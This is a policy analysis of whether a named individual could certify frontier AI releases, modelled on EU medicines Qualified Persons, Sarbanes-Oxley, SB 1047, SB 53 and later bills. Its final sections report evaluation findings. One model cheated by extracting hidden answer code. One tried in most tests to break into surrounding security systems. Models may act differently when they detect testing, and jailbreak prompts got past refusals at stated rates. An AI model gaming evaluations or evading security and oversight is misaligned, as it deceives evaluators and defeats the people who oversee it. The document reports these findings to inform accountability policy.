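# Personal certification of frontier AI model releases: what a named signer could attest and be liable for

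## What a personal release certificate is, and how it works for medicines

A personal release certificate is a signed statement by a named individual that a company may release a particular product, on stated grounds. European law has required such certificates for medicines since the 1970s. A batch of a drug cannot be sold in the European Union until a Qualified Person, a scientist with legally defined qualifications, has certified it. The question for AI is whether one named person should also have to sign before a developer releases a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and be personally accountable for the signature. Medicines are the most closely regulated precedent, and most of the work behind a Qualified Person's signature is done beforehand.

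### From approved specification to certified batch

A company that wants to sell a new drug first sends the regulator a dossier of laboratory, animal and clinical evidence. The dossier also describes how the company will make the drug and includes a specification, which lists the tests for the finished product and the acceptable limits for each. If the regulator judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, it grants a marketing authorisation, and the company must then keep to the specification. The regulator therefore decides whether the product as a whole is safe enough to sell.

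Next the factory makes a batch, which in EU law means all the units made from the same initial quantity of material through the same series of manufacturing operations. The factory must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on premises, equipment, training, written procedures and record-keeping that inspectors enforce.

The quality control laboratory then tests samples of the finished batch, and staff compare the results and the production records with what the regulator approved. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU manufacturing guide that covers batch release, lists 21 points for the Qualified Person to confirm at this stage. They include whether the test data meet the registered specification, whether the starting materials came from the approved sources, whether auditors have visited the sites involved and whether any open complaint or recall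 affects the batch.

Last, the Qualified Person certifies the batch or declines to. Article 51 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the EU's general code on human medicines, makes this person responsible for ensuring that the company has made and checked each batch according to national law and the marketing authorisation. The Qualified Person records the certification in a register, which the company must keep available to inspectors for at least five years. Until the certification is recorded, the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site, and the company needs physical or electronic barriers to stop anyone moving it into saleable stock.

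The European Commission's template for the certificate has seven items: the product's name and strength, the batch number, the destination countries, a statement, and the Qualified Person's name, signature and date. The signer certifies in the statement that all manufacturing stages were "in full compliance with the GMP requirements of the EU" and with the marketing authorisation, but the template does not include the words "safe" or "effective".

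The Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things: that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the company has met any additional national duties, and that the register entry exists. Trained staff or outside contractors may carry out the other 21 tasks. The Commission accepts that the Qualified Person will have to rely on the company's quality system, provided he or she has continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. Where several factories contribute to a batch, their Qualified Persons may divide the responsibility, but only in a document that all parties have formally agreed. One purpose of these records is to help investigators of a defect or recall quickly identify who vouched for which step.

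### A batch that fails, and one that passes with a fault

A hypothetical batch of 500 mg tablets shows how little discretion the signer has. The specification requires each tablet to contain between 95.0% and 105.0% of the labelled amount of active ingredient, or 475 to 525 mg. These limits are ordinary, since EU rules cap the deviation at 5% either way at the time of manufacture unless the company justifies a different limit. The laboratory reports 93.8%, or 469 mg, which is below the lower limit.

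Staff first have to find out whether the figure is right. If the investigation shows that an analyst prepared the sample badly, a documented retest can replace the result. If 93.8% stands, the Qualified Person cannot certify the batch, even if he or she thinks, perhaps correctly, that being 6 mg below the limit would harm no patient. Under Annex 16, a Qualified Person may excuse an unexpected deviation only if the product still meets its registered specifications.

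Suppose instead that the tablets test at 99.1%, but a drying step ran twenty minutes longer than the approved process allows. The Qualified Person may still certify the batch if the company has investigated the deviation and corrected its cause, and a risk assessment has concluded that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. This discretion covers departures in how the factory made the batch, but not the limits. A company that finds a limit too strict has to ask the regulator to change it.

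Certifying a medicine for release is a conformity check, in which the signer confirms that the product meets a specification that someone else set and approved beforehand. No authority has approved such a specification for a frontier model, so a signer would instead have to judge that the remaining danger is acceptable.

The certificate's narrow scope also protects the signer. According to the European Commission, the company that holds the marketing authorisation is ultimately responsible for a medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime. If doctors discover after five years that a drug damages the liver, the Qualified Person's certificates were still true if every batch matched its specification.

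### The legal basis and the 2026 reform

Articles 48 to 52 of Directive 2001/83/EC set out the system. Article 48 obliges member states to ensure that every licensed manufacturer has at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal; a company cannot get a manufacturing licence without one. Article 49 sets the qualifications, essentially a university course in pharmacy, chemistry, medicine or a related science followed by practical experience in a licensed manufacturer. Article 50 is a transitional rule for people who already held the post when the original requirements took effect. Article 51 contains the duties described above. Article 52 leaves enforcement to member states, which may use administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin.

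The EU has now adopted a replacement for this directive. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for paediatric medicines research, reports that the Official Journal published the new Directive (EU) 2026/2649 on 3 December 2026. The directive enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to the same notice. *EU Pharma Package* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the 2001 directive continues to govern data protection in the meantime. It should also continue to govern the Qualified Person, unless the final text sets an earlier date for those articles.

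The substance of the rules is almost unchanged. In the compromise text that the Council of the European Union (2026) circulated in February, Articles 151 to 154 carry over the existing rules on availability, qualifications, duties and discipline, and the detailed qualifications move to an annex. The trade notice *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* comments that this move does not bring "a real relief". Anyone citing the new article numbers should check them against the Official Journal, because the February text still contained inserted articles such as 26b, and EU lawyers normally renumber a text before publication.

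The new directive makes several changes that matter to anyone designing a similar post. The Qualified Person must live and work in the Union, and both the Qualified Person and the manufacturer must ensure that his or her practical experience suits the types of product concerned. A suspension applies across all the manufacturing licences concerned, so a suspended signer cannot continue at another plant. The directive also lets companies make some medicines at small decentralised sites supervised by a central site. The central site's Qualified Person must audit the small sites, and the resources for this work must be proportionate to the sites' number and activity, evidently to prevent signers from certifying medicines without enough staff to check the sites.

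### Two models from finance

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement and the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for the internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud, and state that they have evaluated them and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. A separate section of the Act sets criminal penalties for false certification. This certification depends more on judgment ("fairly present") than the batch certificate does, and it is explicitly qualified by what the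 signer knew, but officers can still measure the accounts against accounting standards and an outside auditor's work.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named people responsible for areas of a bank's work, rather than requiring a certificate for each product or report. Parliament legislated for it in 2013, after the financial crisis and the manipulation of the LIBOR interest rate, when regulators had found it hard to hold senior bankers responsible for failures. Since 2016 banks have had to fill senior posts with people whom the regulators approve in advance. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, such as lending risk or defences against financial crime, and the bank must keep a map showing how these fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can act against a manager responsible for that area who did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably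 have taken. The government later extended the regime to insurers and most other financial firms.

An AI rule could have the chief executive certify a safety report, as with company accounts, or it could make one executive answerable for an area such as preventing the misuse of models in cyberattacks, whether or not that person signs a release.

### Frontier models, safety frameworks and releases

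A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. "Near the limit" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually go by the amount of computation used to train the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above a lower threshold, 10^25. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but a developer knows how much was used before the model is finished, when its capabilities are still uncertain.

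A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding what safeguards a release requires. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework lists a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, describes levels of capability for each, and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. It is the closest thing a frontier model has to a specification, but the company that must meet it also writes it and can change it.

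A release makes a model available to people outside the company that developed it. The developer may open the model to the public through an app, sell access to other businesses through a programming interface, or publish the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. Developers often release a model in stages, starting with a few chosen customers. They also keep changing the model and its safeguards after release, whereas a batch of tablets stays as it was when the Qualified Person certified it.

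### Signing, deciding and being liable

Calls for someone to "sign off" on AI models tend to conflate signing, deciding and being liable. A signer makes a statement under their own name that others may rely on. A decider has the power to release the product or hold it back. A liable person faces a penalty if the statement was false or the release did harm. One person can have all three roles, but a law can also divide them.

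Under medicines law, the Qualified Person certifies each batch, and managers decide whether and when to sell it. Managers cannot lawfully sell an uncertified batch, so the Qualified Person can block a sale but cannot order one. The company is responsible for the drug, while the Qualified Person is responsible only for the check. The directive allows a Qualified Person to be suspended, and national law may add other penalties.

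Sarbanes-Oxley brings the roles closer together, because the officers who sign the accounts also run the business, but their signature does not authorise any particular transaction. A British senior manager can be liable for a loan book without having signed any of the loans.

Senior executives at AI developers generally decide whether to release a model, often on the advice of an internal safety group. Suppose a rule required the head of safety to sign the certificate. She certifies a model on the assumption that a filter will block requests for help with pathogens, and a week later the chief executive launches it with the filter switched off for large customers. Her statement was true when she made it, and she had no say in the launch, but a rule that simply punishes "the signer" would hold her liable and not him. To avoid that, the drafter has to specify separately what she attests, whether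 her refusal to sign would stop the launch, and who is liable for changes made after she signs. The veto needs particular care, because a company that can replace a reluctant signer by the next morning still controls the decision, even though the signer bears the liability.

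## What has been proposed and what the law already requires

In 2024 the California Legislature passed a bill that would have required a senior officer of each large AI developer to sign for its frontier models, but the governor vetoed it. The laws that California and New York later adopted impose duties on companies instead. Several 2026 proposals would again apply to individuals, but most would punish a person after a violation without requiring anyone to sign beforehand.

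### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and legislators amended it repeatedly over the next six months. From June onwards, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It targeted "hazardous capabilities", meaning the ability to make certain harms significantly easier to cause, chiefly mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also counted damage of the same size from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes if a human did them.

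The April draft had two kinds of certificate. Before training a model, a developer had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning it could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes others might later make to the model. It could rely on a comparison, for instance that the new model would do worse on all relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked dangerous capabilities, and would be no more capable in general. A developer that made the determination then filed a certificate, under penalty of perjury, giving its basis. If the determination was an honest mistake, the developer still complied as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other duties.

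A developer that could not make this determination had to write a safety and security protocol, make sure it could shut the model down, and make specific senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol. Each year it also had to send a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, a certification of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

The bill required more specific certification for harmless models than for potentially dangerous ones. If testing after training showed that a model was harmless, the company had to file a certificate for that model, including its test methods and results, no later than 30 days after widespread use began. For a model that might be dangerous, an officer signed a yearly statement about compliance in general. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of being used to cause critical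 harm, but it did not require anyone to sign a statement at release that a model met this condition.

The June draft lowered the standard for developers, who now needed only to "provide reasonable assurance" that a model lacked a hazardous capability. A new definition specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The determination became optional and was renamed the "limited duty exemption". But the annual certification now had to be made under penalty of perjury, so a chief technology officer who signed a false one could have faced prosecution.

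Perjury in California requires a wilful false statement about something material and carries two to four years' imprisonment. An officer who honestly believed that the company had complied would not have been guilty just because the model later did harm. But the state's penal code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as if the speaker knew it to be false. That is a problem for someone certifying compliance with duties that depend on what strangers might do with a model. Anyone redrafting the California clause would be wise to copy the Sarbanes-Oxley qualifier, "based on the officer's knowledge".

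Critics of the bill warned that it could send developers to prison. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the perjury provisions. His office said the bill no longer contained criminal penalties, but maintained that opponents had misrepresented the clause. The amendments also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, so the statements would go to the state's attorney general, and changed the developer's main duty from giving reasonable assurance to taking reasonable care.

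The version the legislature passed still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release, and again every year while the model remained in use. The statement had to assess the critical harms the model could cause and the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them. It also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer had reviewed. A modified version of a model did not need its own statement if the original already had one.

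This is the closest an American legislature has come to a release certificate. A named officer would have signed a statement for a particular model and given the grounds for it. But the company could have launched the model up to a month before filing the statement, so an officer's refusal to sign would not have stopped the launch. The developer, not the officer, would have been liable for penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

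Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He did not discuss the officer's signature, so the veto is weak evidence that a signing duty is politically impossible. The removal of the perjury clause a month earlier is better evidence of what opponents objected to.

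### Proposals in 2026 that reach individuals

The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, published in February 2026, proposes personal certification by name. It likens AI companies to listed companies before 2002 because they report on their own products, outsiders know much less than they do, and nobody is personally liable for misrepresentation. It would adopt personal certification, independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It also proposes two provisions with no financial counterpart. Companies would have to disclose design features that make their systems seem human, and they could not escape responsibility by treating an AI system as a legal person.

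The paper's abstract leaves out most of what a drafter needs, including who would sign, how often, and what penalty they would face. If the proposal follows the finance law closely, chief executives would certify periodic reports, and a company could release several models between certificates. The paper's concern with misrepresentation also suggests that an officer would be accountable for a false account of a model's safety, and that an accurate account of a dangerous model would satisfy the rule. A release certificate would need to go further, because its signer has to state that the company may release the model.

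In *No one is personally accountable for AI*, an opinion piece published by Fortune in October, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) writes from an executive's perspective. He co-founded Nutrafol, which makes hair-growth supplements, and writes that he was legally responsible there for any harm its products caused. He now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, so the rule he is asking for would apply to the leaders of companies he partly owns. He points out that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable, while one whose decisions contribute to a suicide or a large cyberattack faces no comparable personal risk.

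Tsetis wants executives to face consequences when they release systems they know pose serious risks, when they underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, and when they hide problems from regulators or the public. He does not want to punish them for every failure, since nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe. He leaves it to others to decide whether the consequences should be civil or criminal.

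The conduct he lists falls under two standards of fault. An executive who hides a known problem acts knowingly, but one who underfunds a safety team may never learn what the team would have found, so a law would have to cover carelessness to punish that. None of this conduct involves a signature, but a certificate could still help enforce such a law, because a signed list of the evidence an executive had seen would make it easier to prove what he or she knew.

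The heaviest penalties are in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 23 September 2026. The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would also need the department's approval before deploying a model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

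The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence itself, and the definition of that term could affect who might go to prison. Stan describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, is broader. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, an executive could break the law with a model that only equals people in many fields, or with one that an outsider could bring to that level with a little extra training. Both accounts also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

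Sanders and Casar's bill would set a maximum of 20 years in prison for violating or trying to circumvent the bans and pauses, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the individuals who could face penalties are certain company decision-makers, and people unconnected to a company, who violate the law recklessly. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An executive who read an internal warning that a model might be prohibited and went ahead anyway could be reckless without being sure that the warning was right.

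The sponsors' summary includes no requirement that an officer sign anything. But the bill does provide for a company licence and official approval of the product, which are most of what accompanies the signature in European medicines law. If the department's approval described the model and its safeguards in enough detail, an officer could certify that the company was releasing exactly what the department had approved, which is the kind of conformity check a Qualified Person makes. Of the proposals made so far, this one comes closest to making such a check possible, though its sponsors have not asked for one.

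Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also plans a Human Control Over AI Act, but its terms are not yet settled enough to compare with the others.

### Measures that bind companies

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year after vetoing its predecessor, SB 1047. Since 1 January 2026, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

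SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The report is due earlier than the statement in SB 1047, which could follow a month after the launch. However, no officer has to sign it, and the company does not have to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. A legislator who wanted a release certificate in California could start by amending SB 53 to require the signature and that conclusion in the report.

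The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but individual officers face none under the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for staff who assess or manage safety risks. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. An officer who has received such a report will find it hard to claim ignorance of its contents under any rule that penalizes knowing violations.

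New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required the developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. That requirement would have identified the people responsible without exposing them to any penalty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments, which dropped the prohibition and replaced much of the text with transparency duties similar to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report serious incidents, and penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 notice, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act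 For Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois's SB 315 and a draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also regulate companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill based on strict liability, under which an injured person can recover damages without proving that the developer was at fault. Because the victim's case would then depend on harm and its cause, a certificate would matter less to that case than to any later dispute inside the company about who should have prevented the harm.

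The main proposal in Congress for regulating companies is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Accounting Today, the largest developers would have to publish risk-management frameworks, submit to audits by independent verifiers, and report critical safety incidents within days of discovering them. The government would license the verifiers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends the idea by noting that drug companies do not make the final decision on whether their trial results are good enough, and that listed companies do not audit themselves.

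Supporters of independent verification and supporters of personal liability disagree about what is wrong with the present arrangement. The Fortune commentary objects that a company with billions at stake judges its own product, and argues that someone outside should check. Tsetis accepts audits as welcome but thinks executives will take too many risks as long as only the company pays. Having an employee sign does little about the conflict of interest, because the company still pays the signer's salary. Sarbanes-Oxley addresses both problems by requiring an outside audit as well as the officers' certificate. The FRONTIER Act duties that Accounting Today lists correspond only to the auditor's part.

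The same Accounting Today opinion piece criticizes the act for responding to dangers only after someone has discovered them, because that is when the reporting deadline starts. This criticism is fair to the incident rules but less fair to the frameworks and audits, which can reveal a weakness before it causes an incident.

Six technology chiefs signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Tsetis notes that the accord is voluntary and commits the companies to internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety. The signers made a general commitment and did not vouch for any particular model. A chief executive whose company ignored the accord would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

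### The terms side by side

| Text | Who signs or is exposed | What is attested or punished | How often | Fault standard | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft (California Legislature) | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer signs | Company's compliance with the bill | Yearly | Wilful falsehood, for perjury | Prison for the signer; civil penalties for violations |
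| SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed | Same officers sign; company is exposed | Compliance, with an assessment of remaining risk | Within 30 days of first release, then yearly | Reasonable care by the company | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* | An individual; post not given in the abstract | Probably the accuracy of safety reporting | Not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract |
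| Tsetis | Company leaders; no signature | Releasing known dangers, ignoring or underfunding safety teams, hiding problems | After the conduct | Mainly knowledge | Civil or criminal, left open |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Decision-makers and other individuals; no signature in the summary | Breach of the bans and pauses | After a violation | Recklessness, as reported | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution or similar for companies |
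| SB 53 | Company | Published framework; report on each model | Yearly review; each new or substantially modified model | Good faith and reasonableness excuse a false statement | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended | Company | Transparency duties similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Company leaders sign; nobody is exposed | Commitment to controls, audits and board oversight | Once | None | None |

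None of these texts sets out a full release certificate, meaning a signed judgment that the company must have before it can launch. SB 1047 as passed would have required a named officer to sign for a particular model, but the launch would not have depended on that signature. The Sanders-Casar bill would make a launch depend on approval, but the approval would come from the government. Tsetis's proposal and the prison terms in the Sanders-Casar bill would punish individuals afterwards.

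The differences are easier to see in the earlier case of the chief executive who switches off a safety filter after a colleague has certified the model. Suppose the colleague was the chief technology officer, training used $300 million of computing power, and criminals using a customer's account then do $600 million of damage to a power grid.

Under the June draft of SB 1047, the chief technology officer would not have committed perjury if she signed before the filter was turned off. If her next yearly certificate fell due afterwards and she knew about the change, she could not have truthfully sworn that the company had complied. The perjury clause did not cover the chief executive, who had signed nothing. Under the version the legislature passed, the company would have faced a penalty of up to $30 million for a first violation, plus any damages, and neither officer would have faced prison.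 Under SB 53, the company could owe up to $1 million if its published report had become misleading about the filter, and the law imposes no penalty on either officer.

Tsetis would target the chief executive if he knew how dangerous the model was without the filter. The Sanders-Casar bill might also apply to him. If the department had approved the model only with the filter in place, he would have deployed a version it had not approved, and prosecutors would have to show that he did so recklessly.

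In this example, the rules that require a signature put pressure on the officer who told the truth, while the man who made the decision is covered by the rules that punish conduct. A drafter could combine the two kinds of rule by requiring the decision-maker to sign, or by making it an offence to change a certified safeguard without a new certificate.

### The position after the November 2026 elections

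The November elections did not change the existing state laws. SB 53 remains in force in California, and New York's act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Together they require the largest developers to publish extensive information about their models, but neither requires a named officer to certify that a model is fit for release.

The federal bills have very little time. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass even before the vote. Trump has also resisted calls for greater oversight and can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

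The FRONTIER Act has bipartisan sponsors and requires less, so it is more likely to pass in some form. Reports describe a rewrite of the bill, and any amendment should be based on the newest text. Amending it would be the simplest federal route to a personal certificate, since the act already has frameworks that an officer could certify against and verifiers who could check the claim. Its sponsors would also have to decide whether federal law should replace state rules, which could prevent California or New York from adding their own signature requirements.

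## Deciding what the signature attests

The Qualified Person can sign a short statement because a regulator has already approved the drug. No regulator has approved a frontier model in this way, so the officer who certifies one must sign either a narrower statement, about the evidence or the company's procedures, or a much wider one, about whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

### Where the comparison with a batch breaks down

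A conformity check depends on earlier work by other people. In the tablet example, a regulator had already approved the limits, and the laboratory had a reliable way to measure the active ingredient.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes this kind of approval possible for drugs and whether frontier AI meets the same conditions. A drug regulator can identify the exact molecule it is approving. The drug could in theory cause any number of harms, but the regulator knows most of the ones to look for, which keeps the list manageable. For example, many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have measured liver damage for decades, and a company can estimate from its trials how often a new drug will cause it.

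Frontier models meet these conditions poorly. Anyone who trains a model further on new data, or connects it to new tools, can change how dangerous it is, so the regulated product is hard to define. A model can also do harm inside the company before any release. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to some of the possible harms, and warn that there may be others nobody has imagined yet. They cite the stress tests of the financial system before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Someone who vouched for a bank based on those tests could have reported every result accurately and still been badly wrong about the bank's safety.

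The testing also differs, because a laboratory measures an ingredient that it knows is in the tablet, while people who test a model for dangerous abilities have to search for them. They must think of the right task, give the model suitable tools and persist long enough to see what it can do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the tasks had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in use.

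In one respect, a signer who vouches for a model's safeguards is more like someone certifying a lock than a medicine. Patients want a medicine to work as intended, but some of a model's users want it to do what its developer has tried to prevent. They can keep changing their approach until something works, then share the method.

Finally, the company usually writes the thresholds that its own model has to stay below. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes updated thresholds for two of the most serious dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold, since the early ones were rough guesses. But an AI developer can change a limit it dislikes on its own, whereas a drug company has to persuade the regulator to change it.

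### What 3,000 clean tests can establish

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and it refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate were p, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row would be (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.001. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. The general shortcut, called the rule of three, is that the upper bound after n attempts with no failures is about 3/n.

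At a failure rate of 0.1%, a billion requests of the same kind would produce a million failures. The true number might be zero, but testers cannot tell which from 3,000 clean tests. To lower the upper bound to one expected failure per billion requests, they would need about three billion clean attempts.

Most real requests are harmless, which lowers the number of successful attacks the bound allows. If one request in 10,000 is an attack like those tested, a billion requests contain 100,000 attacks, and the bound allows up to 100 successes. Whether 100 is tolerable depends on what each success provides. A hundred phishing emails would do far less harm than one working attack on a power grid.

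The calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent and that real attackers resemble the testers, and both assumptions are hard to defend for a model. If the 3,000 prompts were variations on 30 basic ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 10%. If real attackers use a method that no tester tried, the bound does not apply to them. Even an attacker who uses the tested methods can retry, and at a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

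Tablets meet both assumptions much better, because the untested tablets came from the same process as the tested ones and do not change in response to the test.

Real results are often less clean than in this example. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and so let through 8.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. OpenAI also relies on classifiers, separate programs that screen for misuse, and on monitoring after the fact. A classifier that stops 99% of such requests would cut the share that succeed from 8.5% to 0.085% only if its mistakes were unrelated to the model's, and an attacker will look for a prompt that defeats both. A certificate would therefore have to rest on tests of the whole system.

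### The evidence a signer would have had in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

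METR's usual method counts cheating as failure and gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond the range its tasks can reliably measure. When it discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years). METR did not consider any of these figures robust. An officer who quoted only the 11.3 hours would have misled the reader, even though that figure came from METR's standard method.

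After the main measurement failed, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and therefore did not believe that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This conclusion is plausible, but it came from expert judgment.

An officer could not have presented this evaluation as independent verification either. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

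METR also found the model's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI was detecting such behaviour and sharing what it found. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A lower impurity reading for a batch of tablets is good news, but the signer of a model release would need to know how the company had obtained a cleaner result before relying on it.

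The evidence on Astra was clearer about its dangers than about its safety. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

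A Qualified Person who receives an inconclusive test result keeps the batch in quarantine until the laboratory resolves it. OpenAI did something similar when it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. But the definition of the Critical threshold sets no numerical limit that another test could measure Astra against, so experts had to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, after the model had taken over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

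In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" under its framework. No individual signed this published risk judgment. OpenAI promised more detail about the safeguards when the model launched, and it was still running a new round of adversarial testing. A named signer would have had to decide whether to wait for the test results.

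OpenAI also tested whether models would try to break into surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A result of zero is stronger evidence when there are more tests. By the rule of three, zero attempts in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and zero in 300 runs with a rate of up to about 1%.

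Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, gave more favourable conclusions. Anthropic treated the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI development that it could attribute to AI. It assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low".

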